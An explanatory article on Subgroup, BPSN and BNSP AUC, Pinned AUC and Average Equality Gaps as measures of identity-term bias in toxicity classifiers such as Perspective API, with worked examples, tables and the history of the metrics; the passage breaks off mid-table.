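# Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC as tests of identity bias in toxicity classifiers

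## How a toxicity classifier is scored and what AUC measures

Subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC are three statistics for testing whether a toxicity classifier handles comments that mention an identity group differently from other comments. A toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, proposed them in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) because such classifiers had learned to link words like "gay" and "muslim" with toxicity. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive", where "positive" means toxic and "background" means the comments that do not mention the group. All three statistics apply an older measure, AUC, to different subsets of the same test comments.

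### Scores and labels

The classifier that Borkan and colleagues tested belongs to Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw opened in 2017. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the service's closing date as 31 December 2026. A website sends the service a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1, such as the 0.9 in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes this number as a toxicity probability. A score of 0.9 means that a reader is very likely to find the comment toxic, not that they would find it very toxic. The service has a separate score for severe toxicity.

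Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 languages and further scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. It suggests that sites use the scores to give commenters feedback, help moderators review comments, or let readers filter what they see. An early page from Conversation AI, the research project around the service, advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors.

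Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Because this definition depends on how a comment affects readers, the training data has to come from readers. Crowd workers rate each comment as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Borkan and colleagues used Civil Comments, a set of about 1.8 million comments from news sites. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that the set had almost 9,000 raters, with 3 to 10 of them on a typical comment. According to Google's TensorFlow catalogue of datasets, the label is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic, so a comment that seven out of ten raters called toxic has a label of 0.7.

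AUC needs a yes-or-no label, though, and a common way to get one is to take the majority vote. The TensorFlow catalogue's entry for a multilingual set of Wikipedia comments describes this rule. A 6–4 split and a 10–0 vote then count the same. Some of the lost disagreement is systematic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a 2021 survey, found that participants' ratings varied with their own experience of harassment and with whether they belonged to a group that harassers often target.

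 Borkan and colleagues take the labels as reliable for the purpose of the test and say openly that this assumption fails in some uses.

### Thresholds, error rates and calibration

For example, a classifier scores ten comments, five toxic and five non-toxic. It gives the toxic ones 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, and the non-toxic ones 0.75, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Every toxic comment scores higher than every non-toxic one, except that the non-toxic comment at 0.75 scores higher than the toxic ones at 0.70 and 0.60.

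To act on these scores, a site has to pick a threshold, the score above which it treats a comment as toxic. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags six of the ten comments. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments above the threshold, here five out of five, or 1.0. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic comments above it, here one out of five, or 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false positive but misses two toxic comments, so the FPR drops to 0 and the TPR to 0.6.

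The base rate is the share of toxic comments in a set. It is 50% in the example but much lower on most real forums. Across Civil Comments, for example, it is 8%. It also varies widely by topic. Borkan and colleagues found a base rate of 28% among the Civil Comments that mention homosexual people.

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 80 of every 100 comments scored 0.8 are toxic.

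### AUC as an area and as a count of pairs

AUC is short for "area under the curve", and the curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which engineers first used in signal detection. It plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. For the ten comments, some of its points are:

| Threshold | Toxic comments above it | TPR | Non-toxic comments above it | FPR |
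|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.72 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |

The curve steps up each time the threshold passes a toxic comment and right each time it passes a non-toxic one. Its height is 0.6 over the first fifth of its width and 1.0 over the rest, so the area under it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.92. Perfect separation gives an area of 1.0, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

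Each non-toxic comment adds one column to that area. The column is one fifth wide, and its height is the share of toxic comments that score higher. The total area is therefore the share of toxic/non-toxic pairs in which the toxic comment scores higher. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The top three toxic comments each outscore all five non-toxic ones, which makes 15 pairs, and the toxic comments at 0.70 and 0.60 each outscore four, which makes 8 more. The total is 23 out of 25, or 0.92, which matches the area.

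In general, if $S_1$ is the score of a random toxic comment and $S_0$ that of a random non-toxic one,

$$\text{AUC} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1 = S_0).$$

*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that the share of correctly ordered pairs equals the area under the curve. Leaving ties aside, the idea is to draw a random non-toxic comment and use its score as the threshold. The TPR at that threshold is the chance that a random toxic comment scores above it. Thresholds drawn this way spread the FPR evenly between 0 and 1, so the average TPR over many draws is the area under the curve. A tie counts as half a correct pair. If the toxic comment at 0.70 had scored 0.75, the same as the harmless one, the count would be 23.5 and the AUC 0.94.

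The count of 23 is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another. AUC is U divided by the number of pairs. Ranking the comments gives U without comparing every pair. When all ten comments are ranked from lowest to highest, the ranks of the toxic ones add up to 38 (5 + 6 + 8 + 9 + 10). Subtracting 15, the smallest total that five ranks can have, gives 23. On Civil Comments, this method avoids roughly 240 billion comparisons.

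Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained these equivalences to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their example, one reader rated 109 CT images on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The pair count and the area under the straight-line ROC curve both came to 0.893. They also gave a formula for the standard error, which was 0.032 for the CT images. The same formula gives about 0.09 for the ten comments, so their AUC of 0.92 is very imprecise. The same caution applies to any identity group with few test comments.

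A model's AUC also depends on the test set. The larger of the two new models that Lees and colleagues built scored 0.977 on English comments from Perspective's own traffic, but 0.607 on a set of veiled insults and microaggressions, even after further training for that task.

### What changes AUC and what leaves it alone

U depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example leaves the AUC at 0.92, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would now flag nothing. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) counts this as a defect, because AUC doesn't measure calibration. Borkan and colleagues valued AUC's independence from any threshold. Different sites apply different thresholds to the same scores, or use the scores only to sort a queue, and a bias measure tied to one threshold can change drastically at another. A site that has already chosen a threshold still needs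 to check its own error rates.

AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate, because the TPR is calculated only from toxic comments and the FPR only from non-toxic ones. Suppose every non-toxic comment in the example appeared nine times. The base rate would fall from 50% to 10%, but AUC would still be 0.92, with 207 of 225 pairs ranked correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, however, precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, would fall from five in six to five in fourteen.

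Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, used simulations to test whether class imbalance affects AUC. They drew sets of 10,000 items with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, kept the score distributions fixed, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The median AUC stayed constant, while the area under the precision–recall curve, an alternative measure, changed drastically.

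*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a change in base rate leaves AUC exactly unchanged only if the scores within each class keep their distribution, and that discarding a finite number of negatives meets this condition only approximately. Two forums with different base rates will usually differ in other ways too. One may have blunter insults, which are easier to detect and so raise its AUC.

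*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUC can mislead in practice when negatives dominate, since a low FPR may still mean many false positives. Among a million comments with a base rate of 8%, an FPR of 2% produces 18,400 false alarms. A moderator who has to read them should look at precision, but precision is a poor guide for comparing identity groups because it depends on the base rate. If a classifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in two groups with base rates of 8% and 28%, its precision is about 44% in the first and 78% in the second.

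### Unintended bias and equalized odds

Borkan and colleagues say that a model has unintended bias if its performance varies across the groups under test. Their definition covers variation caused by who uses the forum, the raters' prejudices or how the training comments were sampled. They describe the definition as similar to equalized odds, a criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

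A yes-or-no classifier satisfies equalized odds if its TPR and FPR are each the same in every group. A score satisfies equalized odds if it is independent of the group given the true label, so that the error rates match at every threshold. Hardt and colleagues preferred this to demographic parity, which requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. Even a perfect classifier violates parity when base rates differ. On Civil Comments, a perfect classifier would flag 28% of the comments that mention homosexual people and 8% of comments overall.

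Calibration within each group does not guarantee equalized odds either. Suppose a classifier gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.1, and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 200 comments each, so that in both groups 80% of the comments scored 0.8 and 10% of those scored 0.1 are toxic. In the first group, 100 comments get 0.8 and 100 get 0.1. In the second, 20 get 0.8 and 180 get 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the first group has 20 false positives among 110 non-toxic comments, an FPR of 18%. The second has 4 among 166, or 2.4%. A non-toxic comment in the first group is therefore about 7.5 times as likely to be flagged as one in the second.

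Hardt and colleagues' case study of credit scores classifies borrowers by the group they belong to, whereas Borkan and colleagues' test classifies comments by the identities they mention. Raters answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", and a comment entered a subgroup only if it mentioned the identity, regardless of who wrote it. A straight man's comment on same-sex marriage therefore counts towards the homosexual subgroup. The test can show that a classifier penalises talk about a group, but by itself it gives no error rate for comments written by members of that group, whatever their dialect.

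## False alarms on identity words and the first measures, 2017–2018

A few months after Perspective API opened, users found that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences people used to describe themselves. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, tested sentences of her own after reading a Wired feature that used the service to map toxic commenters across the United States. According to Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017), "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" was among the least toxic phrases. Engadget's writer got 77% for "I am a black trans woman with HIV" and 95% for "People will die if they kill Obamacare", which names no identity. Jigsaw replied that the service was a work in progress and that it expected false positives.

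Conversation AI later showed similar errors from a model it called naively trained. The model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82 and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" a score of 0.46.

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* recounts that Jigsaw's model did well on its test data and that the team had audited the raters' labels for bias. After users complained, a second audit found that the labels were correct and that the problem was which comments the training set contained. Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning* explains that if every training comment that mentions sexuality is a personal attack, a model will probably learn to treat any discussion of sexuality as toxic.

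### The cause in the training data

Jigsaw's researchers measured this skew in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a paper for a 2018 conference on AI ethics. Their training set held 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. They gave the same two figures for a dozen other words. About 9.6% of their test comments were toxic, and if the training set had the same base rate, the figures imply roughly how often a comment with each word was toxic:

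| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied share of the word's comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

According to Google, most comments with identity words for race, religion and gender were toxic. In this training set, that is true of "gay" but not of "muslim" or "black". A word can mislead a model even if most comments containing it aren't toxic, as long as it is clearly more common in toxic comments than in others.

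Comment length made the problem worse. Toxic comments tend to be short, and the skew for identity words was strongest among short comments, so a sentence like "I am a gay man" resembled the toxic examples in both length and wording. Dixon and colleagues' model was a convolutional neural network, which can take some account of the words around a term. But the training data had so few harmless examples of "gay" that relying on the word alone rarely produced an error, so training did little to make the model distinguish harmless uses from toxic ones.

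Dixon and colleagues defined unintended bias as better performance on comments with some identity words than on comments with others. They distinguished this from unfairness, which depends on how a site uses the scores. Suppose a model scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. A site that deletes these comments makes the topic harder to discuss. If a site instead reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, it may publish these comments sooner, which disadvantages everyone else. If it publishes all the reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may harm neither group.

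### The template test set and the added text

Real comments were a poor test of this bias because the words that caused the errors also appeared often in abuse. Dixon and colleagues therefore generated 77,000 sentences by inserting about 50 identity words into fixed templates. Half were non-toxic, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all [identity]". Since every word went into the same templates, a difference in scores between "gay" and "straight" could only come from the word.

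This control makes the test less realistic. Borkan and colleagues note that a list of words misses phrases like "same-sex marriage", and that such simple sentences are best at revealing large errors tied to single words. Researchers still use the method to test language models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) swapped identities in templates from HateCheck, a test set for hate speech classifiers, and found the opposite error, in which models miss hateful statements. Hy4, one of the four models tested, had a miss rate 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful statements about women than for the same statements about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM.

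To correct the skew, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. For each affected word, they added enough passages to lower the toxic share of comments containing it to that of the whole set, separately for each range of comment lengths. Most of the new passages must have contained "gay", which appeared in about 640 training comments, some 370 of them toxic. Lowering that share to the overall 9.6% takes roughly 3,200 harmless examples. The researchers assumed that text from published articles was non-toxic rather than labeling each passage. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were non-toxic.

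They then compared the original model with the corrected one and with a control, which had 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles added to its training data. The control tested whether extra text would help regardless of its content. They trained each model ten times because results vary from run to run.

### The equality differences

Their first two measures start from equalized odds, the requirement that error rates match across groups. If FPR is the false positive rate on the whole template set, $\text{FPR}_t$ the rate on sentences containing the word $t$, and $T$ the list of words, then

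$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|$$

$$\text{False negative equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} |\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_t|$$

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses. Both sums are zero if every word has the same error rates. To get error rates at all, the researchers had to pick a threshold, and they chose the one at which the two error rates were equal on ordinary Wikipedia comments.

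| Model | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on templates | Equality difference, false positives | Equality difference, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 | 36.7 |
| Random text added | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 | 36.9 |
| Harmless identity text added | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 | 30.7 |

The targeted text cut the false positive difference by 29% with almost no loss on ordinary comments, while the random text didn't help. Each word can add at most 1 to the sum, so about 50 words cannot add up to 74, and the published figures probably pool all ten training runs. If so, a typical word's false positive rate was about 0.15 away from the overall rate before the correction and about 0.11 after it.

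The sums also ignore whether a word's rate is above or below the overall rate. If the overall false positive rate is 0.10, a word with a rate of 0.30 adds 0.20 to the total, and a word with a rate of 0 adds 0.10, even though the classifier never flags a harmless sentence containing it. The total grows with the number of words on the list and can change with the threshold.

Researchers still use these measures. *C2PO* (2025) adds the two together as a "total bias" score for language models, and *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) applies the same formulas to content domains instead of identity groups.

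### How far the remedy carried

Jigsaw used the same remedy in later versions of Perspective. On real comments, it helped mainly with short ones, where the team had added the most text. Some of the bias remained. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays* later reported a score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% when "a French man" replaced "a Black woman".

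Twitter tried a version of the remedy on a much larger scale. Its model detected "marginal abuse", meaning tweets that break no rule but the company did not want to recommend to people who don't follow the author. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022), in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, first searched for words that predicted false positives. Besides identity words, they found reclaimed slurs, names of countries, and words like "racist" that people use to object to abuse. They then added about 46,000 random tweets containing many of these words. Unlike Jigsaw's passages, these tweets were labeled by human annotators, and nearly 8,000 were abusive.

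To measure false positives, Yee and colleagues computed AUC on abusive tweets without a given word and harmless tweets with it. With the new model, this AUC rose for some words and fell for others, and further experiments did not explain why. The gap between the best and worst words shrank from 0.317 to 0.264. They judged the new model better but its fairness gains minimal.

Later models from other companies have the same fault. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that "gay", "jews", "hindu" and "disabled" were among the words that contributed most when the services mistook harmless text for hate speech.

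### Pinned AUC

Dixon and colleagues also wanted a measure that didn't need a fixed threshold, because many sites don't have one. They used simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short" to show that computing AUC separately for each group can miss bias. The simulated model gave much higher scores to all comments with "short", toxic or not. Within each group, it ranked toxic comments above non-toxic ones equally well, so all three groups had an AUC of 0.93. AUC fell to 0.79 for the three groups together, because harmless "short" comments outscored many toxic comments with the other two words. The combined figure did not show which group was responsible.

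Pinned AUC was their solution. It mixes a sample of one group's comments with an equally large sample of comments in general and computes AUC on the mixture. If $D$ is the full test set, $D_t$ the comments containing the word $t$, and $s$ a sampling function, then

$$pD_t = s(D_t) + s(D), \qquad |s(D_t)| = |s(D)|$$

$$\text{Pinned AUC}_t = \text{AUC}(pD_t).$$

In the simulation, Pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two. Dixon and colleagues also summed the distances between each word's Pinned AUC and the overall AUC, as they had done with the error rates. This total fell from 6.37 for the original model to 4.07 for the corrected one. In an appendix, they warned that the choice of sample could affect how well the measure reveals bias, and they left the question for later work.

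### Why its authors gave it up

In March 2019, the same team warned in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* that Pinned AUC can hide bias unless the balance of toxic and non-toxic comments is carefully controlled. This is because Pinned AUC is an average of four separate AUCs, one for each kind of toxic/non-toxic pair, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. There are four kinds because each comment in a pair can come from the subgroup or from the rest of the mixture.

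Let $p$ be the toxic share of the subgroup's half of the mixture and $q$ that of the other half, and suppose that the other half contains no subgroup comments. Out of every $(p+q)(2-p-q)$ pairs, the four kinds make up the numbers in the third column:

| Toxic comment from | Non-toxic comment from | Number of pairs | Weight if $p = q = 1/2$ | Weight if $p = 2/3$, $q = 1/2$ | AUC for "gay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
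| subgroup | subgroup | $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| rest | subgroup | $q(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| subgroup | rest | $p(1-q)$ | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| rest | rest | $q(1-q)$ | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.95 (assumed) |

False positives show up in the second row because it compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments about anything else. Its weight in the result is 0.25 when both halves are 50% toxic. When two thirds of the subgroup is toxic, the weight falls to 0.17 because there are fewer harmless subgroup comments to form these pairs.

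The last column shows how much this can matter. Its first three values are Borkan and colleagues' results for "gay" when they ran the first Perspective model on the template sentences, half of which are toxic. The fourth value is assumed to be 0.95, which gives a weighted average of 0.875. Deleting half of the non-toxic "gay" sentences at random would leave two thirds of the "gay" sentences toxic and raise the average to 0.909, even though the model would be exactly as biased as before.

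The original templates could not reveal the flaw because every word had the same share of toxic sentences. In Civil Comments, 28% of comments that mention homosexual people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. At these rates, the second row's weight drops to about 0.10. Pinned AUC is therefore least sensitive to false positives for groups that attract a lot of abuse, which are the groups most likely to be affected by them.

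Equal base rates would only partly fix Pinned AUC, because the same average can result from different kinds of error. If the 0.57 and the 1.00 in the table were swapped, the model would be missing toxic comments about gay people instead of flagging harmless ones, but Pinned AUC would still be 0.875.

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) still listed the summed version among the field's bias metrics. Jigsaw's own replacement, also from March 2019, reports Subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC, the first three rows of the table, as separate numbers.

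## The five measures of March 2019, step by step

Pinned AUC combined four kinds of toxic/non-toxic pairs into one number. Borkan and colleagues report three of the four kinds as separate AUCs and add two Average Equality Gaps (AEGs), which compare comments that have the same label. All five measures are calculated by taking two sets of comments and counting how often a comment from one set outscores a comment from the other.

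### Four sets of comments

For a given identity group $g$, the test comments fall into four sets:

| | Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | $D^+$ | $D^-$ |
| Subgroup | $D_g^+$ | $D_g^-$ |

The subgroup contains every comment that mentions a given identity group, and the background contains all the others. A comment about Muslim women therefore belongs to both the Muslim and female subgroups. A comment that mentions only Muslims is in the background for every other group.

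Some later studies define the background differently. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, limits it to comments that mention no identity, which leaves 18,217 of 20,000 test comments. Under the 2019 definition, the background for the Muslim subgroup would also include about 1,500 comments about other groups. Intel's *bias auc*, a program that computes the three AUCs, skips comments without an identity tag, so its background consists only of comments about other groups.

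This choice can change the result. Suppose a classifier scores comments about any minority too high. Toxic comments about other minorities then score especially high, so harmless comments about Muslims rarely outscore them. The bias against Muslims would therefore look smaller with Intel's background than with Surana's.

Studies also differ in how many raters must notice a mention of an identity. Surana sets the cut-off at half of them. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model, puts a comment in the subgroup if its identity score is above zero, so one rater is enough.

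### The three AUCs

The pair count behind AUC works for any two sets of comments. Let $A(X, Y)$ be the share of all pairs in which a comment from set $X$ outscores one from set $Y$, with ties again counted as half. The three AUCs are then

$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = A(D_g^+, D_g^-)$$

$$\text{BPSN AUC} = A(D^+, D_g^-)$$

$$\text{BNSP AUC} = A(D_g^+, D^-)$$

Borkan and colleagues equivalently write the second of these as $\text{AUC}(D^+ + D_g^-)$, where the plus sign between the two sets means they are merged into one test set.

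Subgroup AUC measures how well the classifier separates toxic from non-toxic comments about the group. A high value does not rule out bias, as Dixon and colleagues' simulated scores for "short" showed.

BPSN AUC compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments about anything else. It falls when the harmless comments score too high, which makes false positives likely at many thresholds. BNSP AUC compares toxic comments about the group with harmless comments about anything else, and it falls when the toxic ones score too low. Garg and colleagues give the example "Whites are superior to the rest", which may get a low score because the word "white" has little association with toxicity.

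The names BPSN and BNSP are easy to mix up. In its text, *Scaling Language Models* correctly interprets a low BPSN AUC for Muslims as confusion between harmless text about Muslims and toxic background text. A figure caption in the same paper reverses this, associating a *high* BPSN AUC and a low BNSP AUC with a tendency to classify text about a group as toxic. The last two letters show which subgroup comments are being tested, SN for the harmless ones and SP for the toxic ones.

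If the classifier scores comments about the group exactly as it scores other comments with the same label, then Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC all equal the background AUC, $A(D^+, D^-)$. For a weak classifier that does this, all four might be 0.75, so a value below 1.0 is not in itself a sign of bias.

### The two Average Equality Gaps

The AEGs compare subgroup and background comments that have the same label:

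$$\text{Positive AEG} = \tfrac{1}{2} - A(D^+, D_g^+)$$

$$\text{Negative AEG} = \tfrac{1}{2} - A(D^-, D_g^-)$$

"Positive" and "Negative" refer to the comments' label, not to the sign of the result, so a Positive AEG can be below zero. If the classifier scores both sets alike, a background comment outscores a subgroup comment half the time and the AEG is 0. The AEG is +0.5 if every subgroup comment outscores every background comment with the same label, and −0.5 if every background comment scores higher instead.

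An AEG measures how consistently one set outscores the other, not by how much. If all toxic background comments score 0.80 and all toxic subgroup comments score 0.81, the Positive AEG is +0.5. It would still be +0.5 if the background comments scored 0.10. For this reason, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, place the AEGs between a fairness measure and a significance test. AEGs differ from a significance test, though, because a larger test set makes an AEG more precise without pushing it towards the extremes.

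The AEGs also don't measure accuracy. A classifier that assigned random scores would have AEGs of about 0, a perfect result, but all its AUCs would be about 0.5. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) compared several ways of training a classifier and found that, averaged over 13 identity groups, the fine-tuned models were best on Subgroup and BPSN AUC but not on Negative AEG. Those two AUCs improve when a model becomes more accurate as well as when it becomes less biased.

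Four sets can be paired in six ways, and the five measures cover all but one. The remaining pair, toxic and non-toxic background comments, gives the background AUC.

### The ten comments, split into groups

Suppose that four of the ten comments from the earlier example mention gay people:

| | Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Subgroup | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.75, 0.30 |

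Counting the pairs gives all the values:

| Measure | Comparison | Pairs won by the first set | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background AUC | $D^+$ with $D^-$ | 9 of 9 | 1.0 |
| Subgroup AUC | $D_g^+$ with $D_g^-$ | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
| BPSN AUC | $D^+$ with $D_g^-$ | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| BNSP AUC | $D_g^+$ with $D^-$ | 6 of 6 | 1.0 |
| Positive AEG | $D^+$ with $D_g^+$ | 1 of 6 | ½ − 1/6 = +0.33 |
| Negative AEG | $D^-$ with $D_g^-$ | 1 of 6 | ½ − 1/6 = +0.33 |

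The first four rows add up to 23 correct pairs out of 25, which gives the overall AUC of 0.92. Both wrong pairs are in the BPSN row, where the harmless comment at 0.75 scores higher than the toxic background comments at 0.70 and 0.60. The AEGs show that both toxic and non-toxic comments about gay people tend to score higher than their counterparts in the background.

The effect on users depends on the threshold:

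| Threshold | Background FPR | Subgroup FPR | Background TPR | Subgroup TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches all the toxic comments but also flags a harmless comment about gay people. At 0.8, it makes no errors on comments about gay people but misses two of the three toxic comments about other things. At 0.65, it makes both kinds of error. A low BPSN AUC therefore means that a site has to choose between false positives in the subgroup and missed toxicity in the background, so it doesn't always lead to false positives in the subgroup.

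To compute the measures for a real model:

1. Keep only the comments that raters have checked for identity mentions, and convert each toxicity rating into a yes-or-no label.
2. Run the classifier on every comment and store the scores.
3. For each identity group, split the comments into the four sets.
4. Compute $A$ for each of the six pairings, using ranks instead of comparing every pair, and subtract the two same-label results from ½. Leave out any measure whose sets are too small.
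5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on many random resamples of the test comments to get a confidence interval for each value.

### The sign of an AEG and what zero implies

Borkan and colleagues first define the Positive AEG as an area. For each threshold $t$, let $x(t)$ be the TPR of the subgroup and $y(t)$ that of the background. Then

$$\text{Positive AEG} = \int_0^1 \big(y(t) - x(t)\big)\,dx(t).$$

They then give the probability form used above and a version with the Mann–Whitney U statistic, and state a theorem that all three forms are equivalent, but the integral has the opposite sign from the other two. The integral of $y$ is $A(D^+, D_g^+)$, by the same argument that equates AUC with a share of pairs, and the integral of $x$ is ½. The area is therefore $A(D^+, D_g^+) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is −0.33 for the ten comments instead of +0.33.

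The paper's tables follow the probability form, in which a plus sign means that subgroup scores are higher. Its remark that the subgroup's TPR is higher at the −0.5 extreme fits only the integral. For the Negative AEG, the paper replaces the true positive rates with true negative rates, the shares of non-toxic comments below the threshold. This reverses the sign again and makes the integral agree with the probability form. Anyone who programmed both integrals literally would get −0.33 and +0.33 for the ten comments and might conclude that the toxic and non-toxic scores had moved in opposite directions. The U version is also ambiguous unless it specifies which set's wins U counts, and these have to be the background's.

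Two more theorems link the AEGs to equality of opportunity, the half of equalized odds that requires equal TPRs. If TPRs are equal at every threshold, the Positive AEG is 0, because $y(t) - x(t)$ in the integral is then always 0.

The converse is much weaker. If the Positive AEG is 0, the TPRs are only guaranteed to be equal at some threshold other than the trivial ones that flag everything or nothing. The proof uses the mean value theorem for integrals, by which a continuous difference that averages zero must be zero somewhere, but the location is unknown. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, make the same point about equal AUCs in general. Equality implies only that two continuous ROC curves cross at some unknown point, which may be at a threshold no site would use.

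On a finite test set, even this can fail, because the rates change in steps. Suppose one toxic background comment scores 0.70 and two toxic subgroup comments score 0.30 and 0.80. The background comment scores higher than one of the two subgroup comments, so the AEG is 0. At a threshold of 0.75, the TPR is 0 in the background and 0.5 in the subgroup. At a threshold of 0.50, it is 1.0 in the background and still 0.5 in the subgroup. The TPRs are equal only at thresholds that flag all three comments or none.

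The same example contradicts the paper's remark that two distributions with an AEG of 0 have identical means, since the mean score is 0.70 in the background and 0.55 in the subgroup. An AEG of 0 shows only that neither set has the higher score in more than half of the pairwise comparisons.

The corresponding results for the Negative AEG concern false positive rates, so it is more relevant than the Positive AEG to the false alarms that prompted this research.

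### Seven simulated distributions

To show how the measures behave together, Borkan and colleagues simulated seven ways in which a subgroup's scores might differ from the background's:

| | Simulated difference | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Scores slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | Scores much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
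| C | As B, but with more toxic than non-toxic subgroup comments | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | Scores much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| E | Toxic and non-toxic scores closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| F | Scores more spread out, without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| G | Scores more spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

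In A, the AUCs barely change, but the AEGs are already close to their maximum. Borkan and colleagues describe this shift as too small to confuse harmless subgroup comments with toxic background ones, so a single threshold can still separate toxic from non-toxic comments. The BPSN AUC of 0.99, though, suggests that a few pairs were in the wrong order. Borkan and colleagues do not regard such a shift as a problem for every use of a model.

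In B, the shift is large enough to put about a quarter of the BPSN pairs in the wrong order. The AEGs rise only from 0.42 to 0.5, because 0.5 is their maximum.

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of measure complement each other. Suppose that the scores in each of the four sets follow a bell curve of the same width, with the average toxic comment 5.3 standard deviations above the average non-toxic one. If all subgroup scores then rise by the same amount, the results are:

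| Rise in subgroup scores, in standard deviations | Both AEGs | BPSN AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
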